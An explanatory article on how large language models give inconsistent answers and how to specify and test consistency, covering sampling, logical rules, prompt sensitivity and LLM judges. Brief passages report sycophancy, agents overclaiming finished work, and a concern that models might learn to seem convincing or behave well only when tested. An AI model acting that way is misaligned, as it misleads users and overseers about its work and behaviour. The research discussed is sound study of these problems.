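# Detecting and reducing inconsistent outputs from large language models

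## How a language model can answer the same question differently

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the decision or the substance changes. This second kind of change is called a flip. People now use these models for legal and administrative work in which a flip can change who wins or what gets approved, and researchers have begun to measure how often flips happen.

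*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used questions based on 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented, since a split panel usually means a hard case. The researchers had a model condense each decision into three paragraphs of fact and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise the case. Each question asked which of two parties should prevail. The researchers sent each question, with identical wording, 20 times to each of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, using the settings that should make output most repeatable. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5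 on 50.4%.

One of the questions concerned a Colorado statute that denied criminal-charge records to anyone who wanted them for direct advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme challenged it on free-speech grounds. GPT-4o favoured the same side in 12 of its 20 answers, Claude 3.5 in 11 and Gemini 1.5 in 10. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from across the dataset found no unsound analysis, and the answers differed because they gave different weight to the same arguments.

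The test behind these figures is strict, because a model that names the less favoured party only 2% of the time still has about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 tries. The questions were also chosen to be hard, and the companies have since replaced all three models. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a very different result with the newer GPT-5. It used a road-accident case that two other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges, in which the court must choose between Kansas law, which capped damages for pain and suffering, and Nebraska law, which did not. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 reached the outcome that the experiment's designers counted as legally correct, compared with 52% for the judges. But this was a routine question with an intended right answer, so the contrast with the appeals cases reflects the questions as well as the models.

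The same experiment shows why consistency and correctness need separate measurements. Half of the versions called for the law of the state where the accident happened, and the other half for the law of the state where both parties lived. GPT-4.1, an older model, applied the home state's law every time, so it was completely consistent but, by the designers' standard, wrong in half of its runs. Asking again won't reveal a systematic error like this, because the model repeats it in every run.

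### From scores to words

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

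Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, "Colorado" with a logit of 2.0 and "Green" with a logit of 1.9. At temperature 1, their exponentials are about 7.39 and 6.69, which gives "Colorado" a probability of about 52% and "Green" about 48%. Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits to 4.0 and 3.8, and the probabilities become about 55% and 45%. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is "Colorado" every time. This method is called greedy decoding.

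A high temperature does not by itself produce flips. If the logits in the example were 10 apart instead of 0.1, "Green" would come up about once in 22,000 draws at temperature 1. All 200 of GPT-5's correct runs used that temperature. Greedy decoding hides how close a choice was, because it picks the same token whether the probabilities are 52% and 48% or 99% and 1%.

In practice, greedy decoding does not guarantee identical output either. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that at temperature 0 "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls" (an API is the interface through which other software uses a model). Rounding can differ slightly between runs, partly because a server processes a changing number of requests together. These differences will not reverse the order of two tokens with logits of 2.0 and 1.9, but they may if the logits are 2.000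 and 1.999. They can also affect near-ties at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, across several graphics processors and models, the measured numerical variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much the text varies for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. On exact repeats at temperature 0, the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. These counts include any change of wording, so they are weak evidence of how often the answer itself flips.

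Users of several newer models cannot choose greedy decoding. Posner and Saran had to leave GPT-5 at its fixed temperature of 1.0, and according to OpenRouter, which resells access to models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Tests of how much such a model's answers vary therefore have to include the randomness from sampling.

### How one token changes the rest

Each new token becomes part of the input for every token after it, so a single different choice can change the rest of an answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab reports giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York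 City". Both are true, so the responses did not contradict each other at that point, but the model was now generating the rest of each group from different preceding text.

The effect is more serious when the early token states a fact that the conclusion depends on. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model working out who is the British head of state, which answers Queen Elizabeth if it has written that the current year is 2021 and King Charles if it has written 2024. To look for such points, they took one complete answer from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, substituted every alternative that had at least a 5% probability. They then generated 30 continuations from each substitution and compared the answers they reached.

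On one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to the correct option, 8.9, but then gave the result as 9.8 and answered incorrectly. For the first digit of the result, it had assigned a probability of 54% to the token "9" and only 29% to "8". Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would have repeated the mistake. Some of the tokens at which answers diverged were as minor as an opening bracket.

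The frequency of these forks varied widely by task. With 30 questions per task, a statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers to a letter puzzle and in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. These results come from GPT-3.5, an older model, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current models, but the same mechanism exists in any system that generates text one token at a time.

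Bigelow and colleagues describe the behaviour as more "chaotic" than the model's confident final answers suggest. Writers on language models often use the word in this loose way, for any surprisingly large effect of a small change. The mathematical meaning is narrower and concerns how fast tiny differences grow in a system that follows fixed rules.

### Three comparisons

The Colorado question illustrates the difference between three tests that people often confuse. A tester can submit exactly the same text again, which measures run-to-run consistency. The tester can also use an input variation, a change meant to keep the right answer the same, such as rewording the question or presenting the lawyers' arguments before the state's. Finally, the tester can keep the case and its wording but give the lawyers names that suggest a different ethnicity. The two versions form a counterfactual pair,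 two inputs that differ only in an attribute that should not affect the answer.

Rewording may change a model's answers to some questions much more often than others. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which a researcher gave GPT-4.1 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contested legal questions. The model's verdict flipped on at most 1.8% of the rephrasings for one question and 3.0% for another. For the two least consistent questions, the ranges were 28–52% and 31–47%. An average over all five would have hidden this difference.

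In the road-accident experiment, Posner and Saran tested whether personal details changed how often eight models followed the law. They made one party or the other more sympathetic, for instance by replacing a drug dealer with a paramedic, or a bouncer with someone caring for a sick aunt. These changes had no significant effect on any of the models. The result is somewhat reassuring, but the details concerned sympathy, not sex or ethnicity, so it doesn't settle whether the models have an unfair bias, meaning a systematic difference in treatment that is linked to a group or viewpoint and that the task does not justify. A model with such a bias could treat the same applicant unfairly in the same way on every run.

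Repeating the unaltered input also provides the baseline for the other two tests. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) altered the amount or order of the output requested in a set of contract-reading questions. One alteration changed 5 of 90 labels from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Repeats with no alteration disagreed on 6 of 90 labels under one form of the request and 9 of 90 under the other. Without those repeats, it would have been easy to mistake existing variation for an effect of the new format.

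### Agents and LLM judges

In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as searching a database or editing a file. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs the next action. A different token can therefore change the agent's actions as well as the later text. For example, it may lead the agent to open a different document, and the model then bases its later outputs on different evidence.

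An LLM judge is a language model that people use to decide whether an answer is correct, whether two answers mean the same, or which of two is better. Much of the testing of AI systems now relies on such judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge can also give different verdicts on the same case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined 774 runs in which an agent had left a review incomplete, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 eight times per run whether the agent had admitted the gap. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the runs.

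*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0, chose between the same two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. It picked the same answer every time for 80% of the prompts, and the model whose answers won overall was the same in every rerun. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changing on an identical rerun, but the researchers had picked two models with nearly equal published scores. Much of the variation seems to come from close comparisons. In the tests for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev, a model that outputs a probability that an answer meets a grading criterion, changed its verdict on about 3% of chemistry grading items. All of those items had an average probability within 0.1 of one half.

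A researcher who uses an LLM judge to count how often another model changes its answer will also count some changes in the judge's own verdicts.

### Why people ask for consistency

The oldest reason to want consistent answers is equal treatment. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The toss gave both parents the same odds, but it gave no reason that would also apply to the next family with the same facts.

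National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of two junior lawyers who ask their firm's AI tool the same question about a non-compete clause and get opposite memos. The article also reports the results of running legal tasks 1,000 times each on four models from 2024 and 2025. Multiple-choice questions gave consistent results in 97–100% of runs. For complex legal analysis, where a lawyer would most want help, the range was 17–61%, with both the reasoning and the outcome having to align.

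Auditors need to reconstruct why a system made a decision, and a stable verdict may not be enough for that, because a model can give different reasons for the same verdict. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), LLM judges checked whether texts had followed instructions. Their verdicts were more than 99% stable over repeated trials, but for a criterion about word count, their stated reasons were only 19% stable in one scenario and 30% in another.

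Developers want reproducible tests. If a score rises after they rewrite a prompt, they need to know whether the new prompt caused the increase or the old one would have scored as well on a second attempt. Laws and purchasing contracts may impose further requirements.

Answers to the same question do not always have to match. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, states the common expectation that identical questions should yield identical answers, but accepts that some or all of the differing answers may be viable where the law permits several approaches.

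## Deciding which answers ought to match

A difference between two answers is a fault only if they should have matched, so a tester has to decide which answers should match before measuring inconsistency. Researchers usually write this expectation as a rule that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a corresponding way.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write f(x) for the answer a system gives to input x, and g for some change to the input. The system is invariant under g if

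f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x.

For example, g might turn "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" into "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" The answer should be 100°C both times.

Other changes ought to alter the answer, but in a predictable way. This property is equivariance:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)) for every x,

where g′ is the matching change to the output. If pancakes for two people need 200 grams of flour, pancakes for four need 400. Here g doubles the number of people and g′ doubles the flour. A system that answered "200 grams" both times would be stable and wrong.

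When the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, the content of the model's answer should stay the same, but its letter should change to match the new order. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", listed as option B, and the tester swaps options B and C. A tester who compares only the letters will record an inconsistency when the model correctly changes its answer from B to C, and will miss one when the model answers B both times.

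Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put both properties into a more general form. They take a relation R between inputs and a relation S between outputs, and require S to hold whenever R does. They score each pair of inputs x₁, x₂ and answers y₁, y₂ as

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1.

The bracketed term is 1 if the implication is true and 0 if it is false, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. If R does not hold, the implication is true and φ is 0. For the boiling-point question, R is "the two questions mean the same" and S is "the two answers mean the same". A test for sycophancy, which means changing an answer to agree with the user without any new evidence, keeps the same S but changes R to "the two questions mean the same but reveal different user opinions".

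Pres and colleagues average φ over sampled answers, so the score includes run-to-run variation. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to each of two wordings, the wording has no effect, yet two separate answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester can attribute only the disagreement beyond that 18% to the wording.

### Logical rules

Some rules connect questions that mean different things. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a set of consistency tests for language models, distinguish four:

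- **Negation:** if a statement is true, its opposite is false. A model that answers "yes" to "Is the shop open on Sundays?" should answer "no" to "Is the shop closed on Sundays?"
- **Symmetry:** f(x, y) = f(y, x). Whether two sentences mean the same should not depend on which comes first.
- **Transitivity:** if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z. A model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that a dog is an animal should accept that a golden retriever is an animal.
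- **Additivity:** if two texts get the same label separately, they should keep it when joined. Two favourable reviews should still be favourable as one text.

Each rule fits some tasks and not others. In an example from Jang and colleagues, negating a news sentence about a footballer signing a new contract reverses its meaning, but the topic is still sport. Additivity would be a dangerous rule for a medical triage tool, since two symptoms can be harmless separately and urgent together.

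Symmetry, the rule that swapping two sentences should not change the answer, is hard to apply to a standard language task. In this task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither (a "neutral" pair). "A man is playing a guitar" implies "a man is playing an instrument", but not the other way round. Contradiction works in both directions. Researchers disagreed about neutral pairs. Jang and colleagues cite one study from 2019 that applied the rule to them and another that restricted it to contradictions. They include neutral pairs only if the second sentence is less specific than the first. The measured inconsistency rate for symmetry therefore depends partly on which pairs the tester includes.

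Early models often broke these rules. According to *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019), when the language model BERT labelled a pair of sentences a contradiction, its verdict on the same pair in reverse order was inconsistent about 60% of the time. Training on more labelled examples reduced violations of symmetry but not of transitivity. BERT is old and small by today's standards, but researchers still test for the same properties. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) covers negation, transitivity, implication and mutual exclusivity, with test items generated from databases of facts.

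Logical rules are easy to get slightly wrong. For factual questions, Pres and colleagues propose that if two statements contradict each other, the model must give them opposite verdicts. This works in their example, where one of the statements is taken as true. But "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" contradict each other and are both false, so a model that correctly answered "false" to both would break the rule. The rule should require only that the model not accept both statements.

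High accuracy does not guarantee that a model follows such rules. Jang and colleagues imagine a model that answers ten questions twice, the second time with the two input texts swapped. It gets questions 9 and 10 wrong the first time and questions 1 and 2 wrong the second time. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but four of the ten pairs of answers disagree.

The word "consistency" has no settled meaning. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed research from 2019 onwards and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. They sort them into logical kinds, like the four above, and non-logical kinds, such as keeping to the same moral values in different situations. Jang and colleagues use "factual consistency" for output that agrees with known facts, so a model that repeats the same false statement every time lacks factual consistency,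 although its answers all match. "Self-consistency" is even more ambiguous. In the work that Novikova and colleagues review, it can mean that similar inputs produce similar explanations, or that a model's reasoning agrees with its final answer. Pres and colleagues use it for coherent behaviour across related inputs, and other researchers use it for a method that takes a vote among several sampled answers. A contract that asks for a "consistent" system should therefore state R and S in plain words.

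### What has to match

Choosing S means choosing how closely two answers must agree. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standards. Bitwise determinism requires the output to be identical down to the last character. Distributional reproducibility allows single answers to differ but requires their frequencies to stay the same, so a model that approves a certain case 70% of the time this week also does so next week. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or the task's outcome stays the same.

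Two outputs can have the same outcome but different meanings, so a tester should decide which to compare. For a spam filter, comparing the labels is enough. But suppose an insurer's system produces two letters refusing the same claim, one because the form arrived late and the other because the policy excludes the treatment. A claimant who wants to appeal would need different evidence in each case, so the reasons ought to match as well as the decision.

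Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, tried to compare the principles behind answers instead of their wording. They used moral questions, which often have no agreed right answer. They generated five paraphrases of each of 10,000 questions and collected answers from 11 models. They had a language model state the "rule of thumb" behind each answer, and measured how similar the rules were. The best of these now outdated models scored 0.681, where higher means more consistent.

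The approach is sensible for questions of this kind, but it depends on the extracted rule being faithful to the answer. One example in the instructions for extracting rules pairs the answer that fighting a losing battle is "never worth it" with the rule "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." Cowardice does not appear in the answer. If the extraction step adds ideas like this, some of the measured inconsistency comes from that step rather than the model being tested.

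### Which changes should not matter, and who decides

Pres and colleagues list several changes that should often leave an answer alone, including rephrasing, a longer prompt, misleading cues and irrelevant facts about the user. For the last of these, they split the input into the user's background b and the question q, and ask that

P(· | b, q) ≈ P(· | b′, q).

Under this formula, the model should give each possible answer about as often when the background changes from b to b′. This condition applies only to questions for which the background is irrelevant, and the formula does not specify which questions those are. For example, a home address doesn't affect whether a form is complete, but it matters a great deal for flood insurance.

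Deciding whether a paraphrase means the same as the original takes judgement. Jang and colleagues had three people rate each paraphrase from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original, and kept those with an average of at least 4. Pres and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge could make this decision. That is cheaper than hiring raters, but both a judge model and an untrained rater will probably miss some changes that matter to a specialist. In a contract, for example, the one-word change from "may" to "must" turns a permission into a duty.

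Engineers can run the comparisons, but people who know the task and are responsible for its results should decide which changes to the input shouldn't affect the output. For a benefits system, these would be caseworkers and lawyers. They should list these changes before the test, because once they see that a change altered the output, they may be tempted to decide that it was relevant after all.

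### When a different answer is right

Two different answers to an ambiguous question can both be correct. For example, "How long is the flight to San José?" could refer to the city in California or the one in Costa Rica. The tester can instead require the system to handle the ambiguity consistently, for example by always asking which city the user means.

Other answers depend on facts about the user. If a 19-year-old asks whether they can legally buy beer, the answer should be "yes" in Germany and "no" in the United States, while a 30-year-old should get "yes" in both countries. This is equivariance again, because the answer has to change with age and location as the law prescribes. If the user has stated neither, the system should ask, or explain what the answer depends on.

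Creative work often needs variety. Someone who asks three times for bakery names wants new ones each time, although a limit such as "no more than two words" should apply to all of them. Novikova and colleagues accept that less consistency can help with creative tasks and with adapting to users' needs. They also suggest that inconsistent answers may prompt people to think more critically and check what they read. This seems doubtful, since a person who asks only once never sees the inconsistency.

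Deciding which answers should match is harder when values are contested. Pres and colleagues propose two rules for a system that adapts to groups with different principles. Users with the same profile should get answers that agree on the substance and respect their group's principles. If two groups' principles call for different behaviour, each user's answer should follow their own group's principles. Suppose two people ask whether to lend money to a brother at 5% interest, and one has said that they follow Islamic rules on finance, which forbid charging interest. They should get different advice but the same arithmetic, because a year's interest on £1,000 is £50 for both of them. A system can properly adapt its advice to a user's stated values, but it is sycophantic if it changes its factual answers to fit a user's mistaken beliefs.

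Pres and colleagues add that the profile should come from the user or be obtained with the user's consent, and that a system should not infer it from protected attributes. For example, a system should not assume that a user wants advice on Islamic finance because their name sounds Muslim.

### Why zero flips is unattainable

It may seem safest to demand that no small change ever flips a decision, but no useful system can meet that demand. Imagine a shop's assistant that approves refunds soon after a purchase and refuses them later. Take a message that begins "I bought this 1 day ago" and raise the number by one at a time until it reaches 400. If a one-day difference may never change the decision, day 2 must get the same answer as day 1, day 3 the same answer as day 2, and so on:

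f(x₁) = f(x₂) = … = f(x₄₀₀).

The shop must then approve every request or refuse them all. The same argument applies to all text, because anyone can turn one message into any other by changing one word at a time.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same label. They prove that, for inputs on a continuous scale, a classifier can be globally robust only if it gives every input the same label, however small ε is. For inputs made of separate items, such as categories, the result holds as soon as a single item is allowed to change.

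Their simplest example has one numerical input and five training examples. Standard software learned to output 0 below about 0.6946 and 1 above it. The nearest training example, at 0.7, is about 0.0054 above this boundary. A tester who tried only the training examples, changing each by less than 0.0054, would find no flips. But for an input exactly at the boundary, any decrease flips the output.

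Izza and Marques-Silva prove that a system cannot be stable on every input. Their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" goes further than this proof, because a system could still be stable on nearly all the inputs it receives. In the same example, every input below 0.6 keeps its label under any change of up to 0.09, so a certificate that covered only those inputs would be true.

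Not every irrelevant change can be repeated until it produces a different case. If software deletes the applicant's name before the model receives the file, changing the name cannot change the answer beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. Deleting the name does not force the system to treat all cases alike, because no series of name changes turns a purchase made yesterday into one made last year. Paraphrases that keep the meaning exactly are equally harmless, but if raters accept a similarity of 4 out of 5, small differences can add up over several rewordings until the text describes a different case.

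A requirement must therefore specify where decisions may change. The shop can set a limit of 30 days and accept that day 30 and day 31 get different answers. If there is no natural limit, the system can decline to decide close cases. *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a simple way to do this, in which a classifier abstains whenever an input lies within a chosen distance of its decision boundary. The software checks this by searching for a change within that distance that would flip the label.

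In the example above, this approach with a distance of 0.05 would send inputs between about 0.645 and 0.745 to a person. No change smaller than 0.1 could then turn a 0 into a 1. However, a person would have to handle more cases, including the training example at 0.7, which the classifier had labelled correctly. Small changes could also still move a case between "decided" and "referred", since the chain argument applies to three possible outputs as well as two. But being referred to a person is usually much less harmful than being refused.

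### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism as the normal way to run and evaluate language models. They argue that a model represents a distribution of possible answers, and that forcing it to return one fixed answer hides its uncertainty and makes its reasoning worse. They accept determinism for debugging, for checking that an update has not broken anything, and for some kinds of training.

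Their point about uncertainty rests on simple arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in 16 independent samples is about 15%. By the same arithmetic, a short test can easily miss a rare change in the model's answer. A test that uses greedy decoding may show no harmful replies.

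The evidence on ability and reasoning is much weaker. On a test of recognising sentiment and sarcasm, Joshi and colleagues report that a majority vote over 16 samples beat a single greedy answer by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models. For LLaMA-3 70B, one of the stronger models they tried, the largest gains were only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. On three sets of reasoning problems, they report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 67% with greedy decoding and 82% with 16 samples, but here they counted a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers was right. One of those sets consists of yes/no questions, where 16 random guesses per question would score almost 100%. The reasoning results also cannot count as measurements, because their caption describes the values as "simulated" and a chart of accuracy against the number of samples is labelled "placeholder".

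A gain from majority voting shows that one greedy answer can poorly represent the answers the model would produce over many attempts. Voting still yields a single decision, so the gain is not a reason to avoid giving users one stable answer.

Output can be repeatable without greedy decoding. Sampling software uses a random number generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. If the model's arithmetic also repeats exactly, which batch-invariant computation can ensure, the sample is reproducible. A benefits office could run one case 100 times with recorded seeds and get 70 approvals and 30 refusals. It could then apply a preset rule, such as referring the case to an officer if the split is closer than 90–10. An auditor who repeated the procedure would get the same split. The office would know how uncertain the model was, and the applicant would still receive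 a single decision.

### Objections to consistency as a goal

Pres and colleagues want developers to train models for consistency. One objection they discuss is that this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to specify the right relations and collect the right groups of inputs. They reply that checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing the correct answer. This is often true of paraphrases, but the example of the two Australian cities suggests that it is less true of logical rules, where a plausible specification can penalise correct answers.

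A model could also become consistent in a useless way, for instance by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. Pres and colleagues therefore also want to reward helpful and specific answers. They concede that consistency rules may make a model worse at tasks that call for flexibility, and that nobody yet knows when this happens. Another objection is that hand-built structure has often brought little benefit in machine learning compared with making models larger. Pres and colleagues reply that they would impose the structure on a model's behaviour and leave its design alone.

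Pres and colleagues also raise safety concerns. People are easily persuaded by plausible explanations, so if they judge whether a model's explanations match its behaviour during training, the model could learn to be convincing instead of honest. Strong pressure to behave consistently might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They still think that consistent models would on balance be easier to oversee, because deception is harder to keep up across many related questions. They offer no experiment that settles this, and they do not argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

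## Testing with reworded, reordered and reframed inputs

Once the people responsible for a task have listed the changes that should not affect its answers, a tester can apply those changes to real cases and compare the results. Researchers call the altered inputs variants. They use the term prompt sensitivity for a model's tendency to answer variants of the same prompt (the text given to the model) differently. They disagree about how strong this tendency is, partly because they build and grade their tests differently.

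### Building the variants

Test cases should come from the system's real work. Cases that testers invent tend to be clear, and the model's answers to clear cases rarely flip. Even among the five contested legal questions put to GPT-4.1, a tester who picked only the two with the steadiest answers would have called the model stable. A sensible sample includes randomly chosen cases, to show how often users will see an answer flip, and a separate group of cases on which experienced staff disagreed.

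*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) uses the case of a 72-year-old man with a long history of smoking and a productive cough. He now has more sputum and dyspnea, and on examination he has wheezing and a barrel chest. The model has to choose the most likely diagnosis from four options, and the expected answer is option B, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A tester could vary this case as follows.

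| Change | Variant | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Options numbered 1 to 4 instead of A to D | COPD, now "2" |
| Paraphrase | "Shortness of breath" for "dyspnea" | COPD |
| Option order | COPD moved to last place | COPD, now "D" |
| Typing error | "Weezing" | COPD |
| Stray word | "Please" at the end | COPD |
| Tone | "Hurry up, I haven't got all day" | COPD |
| Language | The whole case in Spanish | The Spanish term for COPD |
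| Framing | "Would it be wrong to diagnose COPD?" for "Would it be right to diagnose COPD?" | "No" instead of "yes" |
| User disagreement | "I don't think that's right", after a correct answer | COPD |

Several of these changes alter the form of the right answer, so the tester should write down the expected form before running the tests. Tests that change the patient's name or ethnic group follow the same steps but check for unfair bias, so they belong in a separate set.

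Rule-based software can introduce typing and spacing errors and reorder options, while paraphrases usually come from a language model. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) had GPT-5.4 replace an exact number of words with equivalents, which let them control how much each paraphrase differed from the original.

At first, each variant should differ from the original in only one way. If a variant has a typing error, a new option order and a rude ending, and the answer flips, it is unclear which change caused it. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, limited their main test to a single added word for this reason. Real messages combine such changes, so a second round can mix them.

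### Checking that the question is still the same

Alkaeed's method shows why people have to check the variants. A program finds the medical terms in a case, looks up candidate synonyms, and picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the original term:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are lists of numbers that represent the two terms. The score is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction, which tends to happen when the terms appear in similar contexts. Such terms do not always mean the same thing.

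Changing "5 mg" to "five mg", or "fever" to "pyrexia", doesn't change the meaning. But Alkaeed also suggests replacing "auscultation" with "stethoscope", which does change it, because auscultation is the act of listening to sounds inside the body and a stethoscope is the instrument.

In the smoker's case, a program might replace "wheezing" with "crackles", since both are abnormal breathing sounds. But crackles are typical of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which is one of the other options. A model that changed its answer to pulmonary edema would be responding to a new fact, and the tester would wrongly count the change as a failure.

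Reordering words can also change an input's meaning. In one pair that Alkaeed classes as having the same meaning, the original begins with a physician who "recommends starting insulin therapy immediately", and the variant begins "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy". The word "immediately" describes when the insulin should start in the original, but in the variant it describes how quickly the physician recommended it, which leaves the start date open.

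Reviewers should know the subject and should not see the model's answers. They also need a concrete question, such as whether a competent doctor could reasonably give different diagnoses for the two versions. This is stricter than asking whether two sentences look alike. Variants that fail the check can still be useful as controls. For example, a model that always answered "COPD" would score perfectly for consistency on the smoker's case, but a version with different symptoms would expose it.

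### Running and grading

The tester submits each variant in a fresh conversation, with the same model version and settings, and repeats the original input several times to see how much the answer varies without any rewording. The grader then has to distinguish changes in an answer's substance from changes in its form. For an agent, the grader has to check its actions as well as its final text.

In Alkaeed's example, the model had to give its diagnosis in JSON, a text format that other software can read, with fields named "answer" and "explanation". With the original wording, the model chose COPD and named the fields correctly. With different vocabulary, it still chose COPD but called the first field "My answer is". With a different sentence structure, it chose pulmonary edema, which is the only flip in the example. The wrong field name could still break the program that reads the output,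 so it deserves its own score.

The explanation for the second answer also mentions the patient's "known history of COPD", while the original case mentions only smoking. Either the model invented this history, or the rewording added it and gave away the answer.

Alkaeed tested older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the medical models ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. The models mostly handled synonyms and simple paraphrases, but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the text included misleading context. Given the examples above, some of these failures may be due to faults in the variants.

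### Is prompt sensitivity a flaw or an artifact?

By 2024, many researchers regarded prompt sensitivity as a basic weakness of language models. Sclar and colleagues in 2023, and several groups after them, had reported that model rankings changed with the wording or format of the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where changing the answer labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four models.

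Hua and colleagues suspected that grading methods contributed to the differences in scores between prompts. Much of the earlier work graded answers with fixed rules. Some rules searched the output for a pattern such as "The answer is B", while others counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. A model that replies "It must be photosynthesis" may be right, but a rule that searches for a letter gives it no credit. If one prompt template (the standard wording around each question) tends to produce letters and another tends to produce sentences, the score changes even if the answers have the same meaning.

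To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding. They graded the answers by fixed rules, where these existed, and also with an LLM judge that was given the correct answer. For Gemma-2, a small open model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge under the fixed rules ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

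Their text also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which must be an error. Twelve values with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.

They measured the stability of rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The table compares the two grading methods on the same models. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

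| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
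| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | no rules available | 0.81 | 88% |

The middle columns support much of the argument. Better grading made the rankings far more stable, and on MATH, the fixed rules, which used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, did as well as the judge. The evidence from GPQA is weaker. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 there, but that figure includes three commercial models. Those models probably beat the four open ones under nearly every template, which would raise the correlation without making comparisons between closely matched models any more stable.

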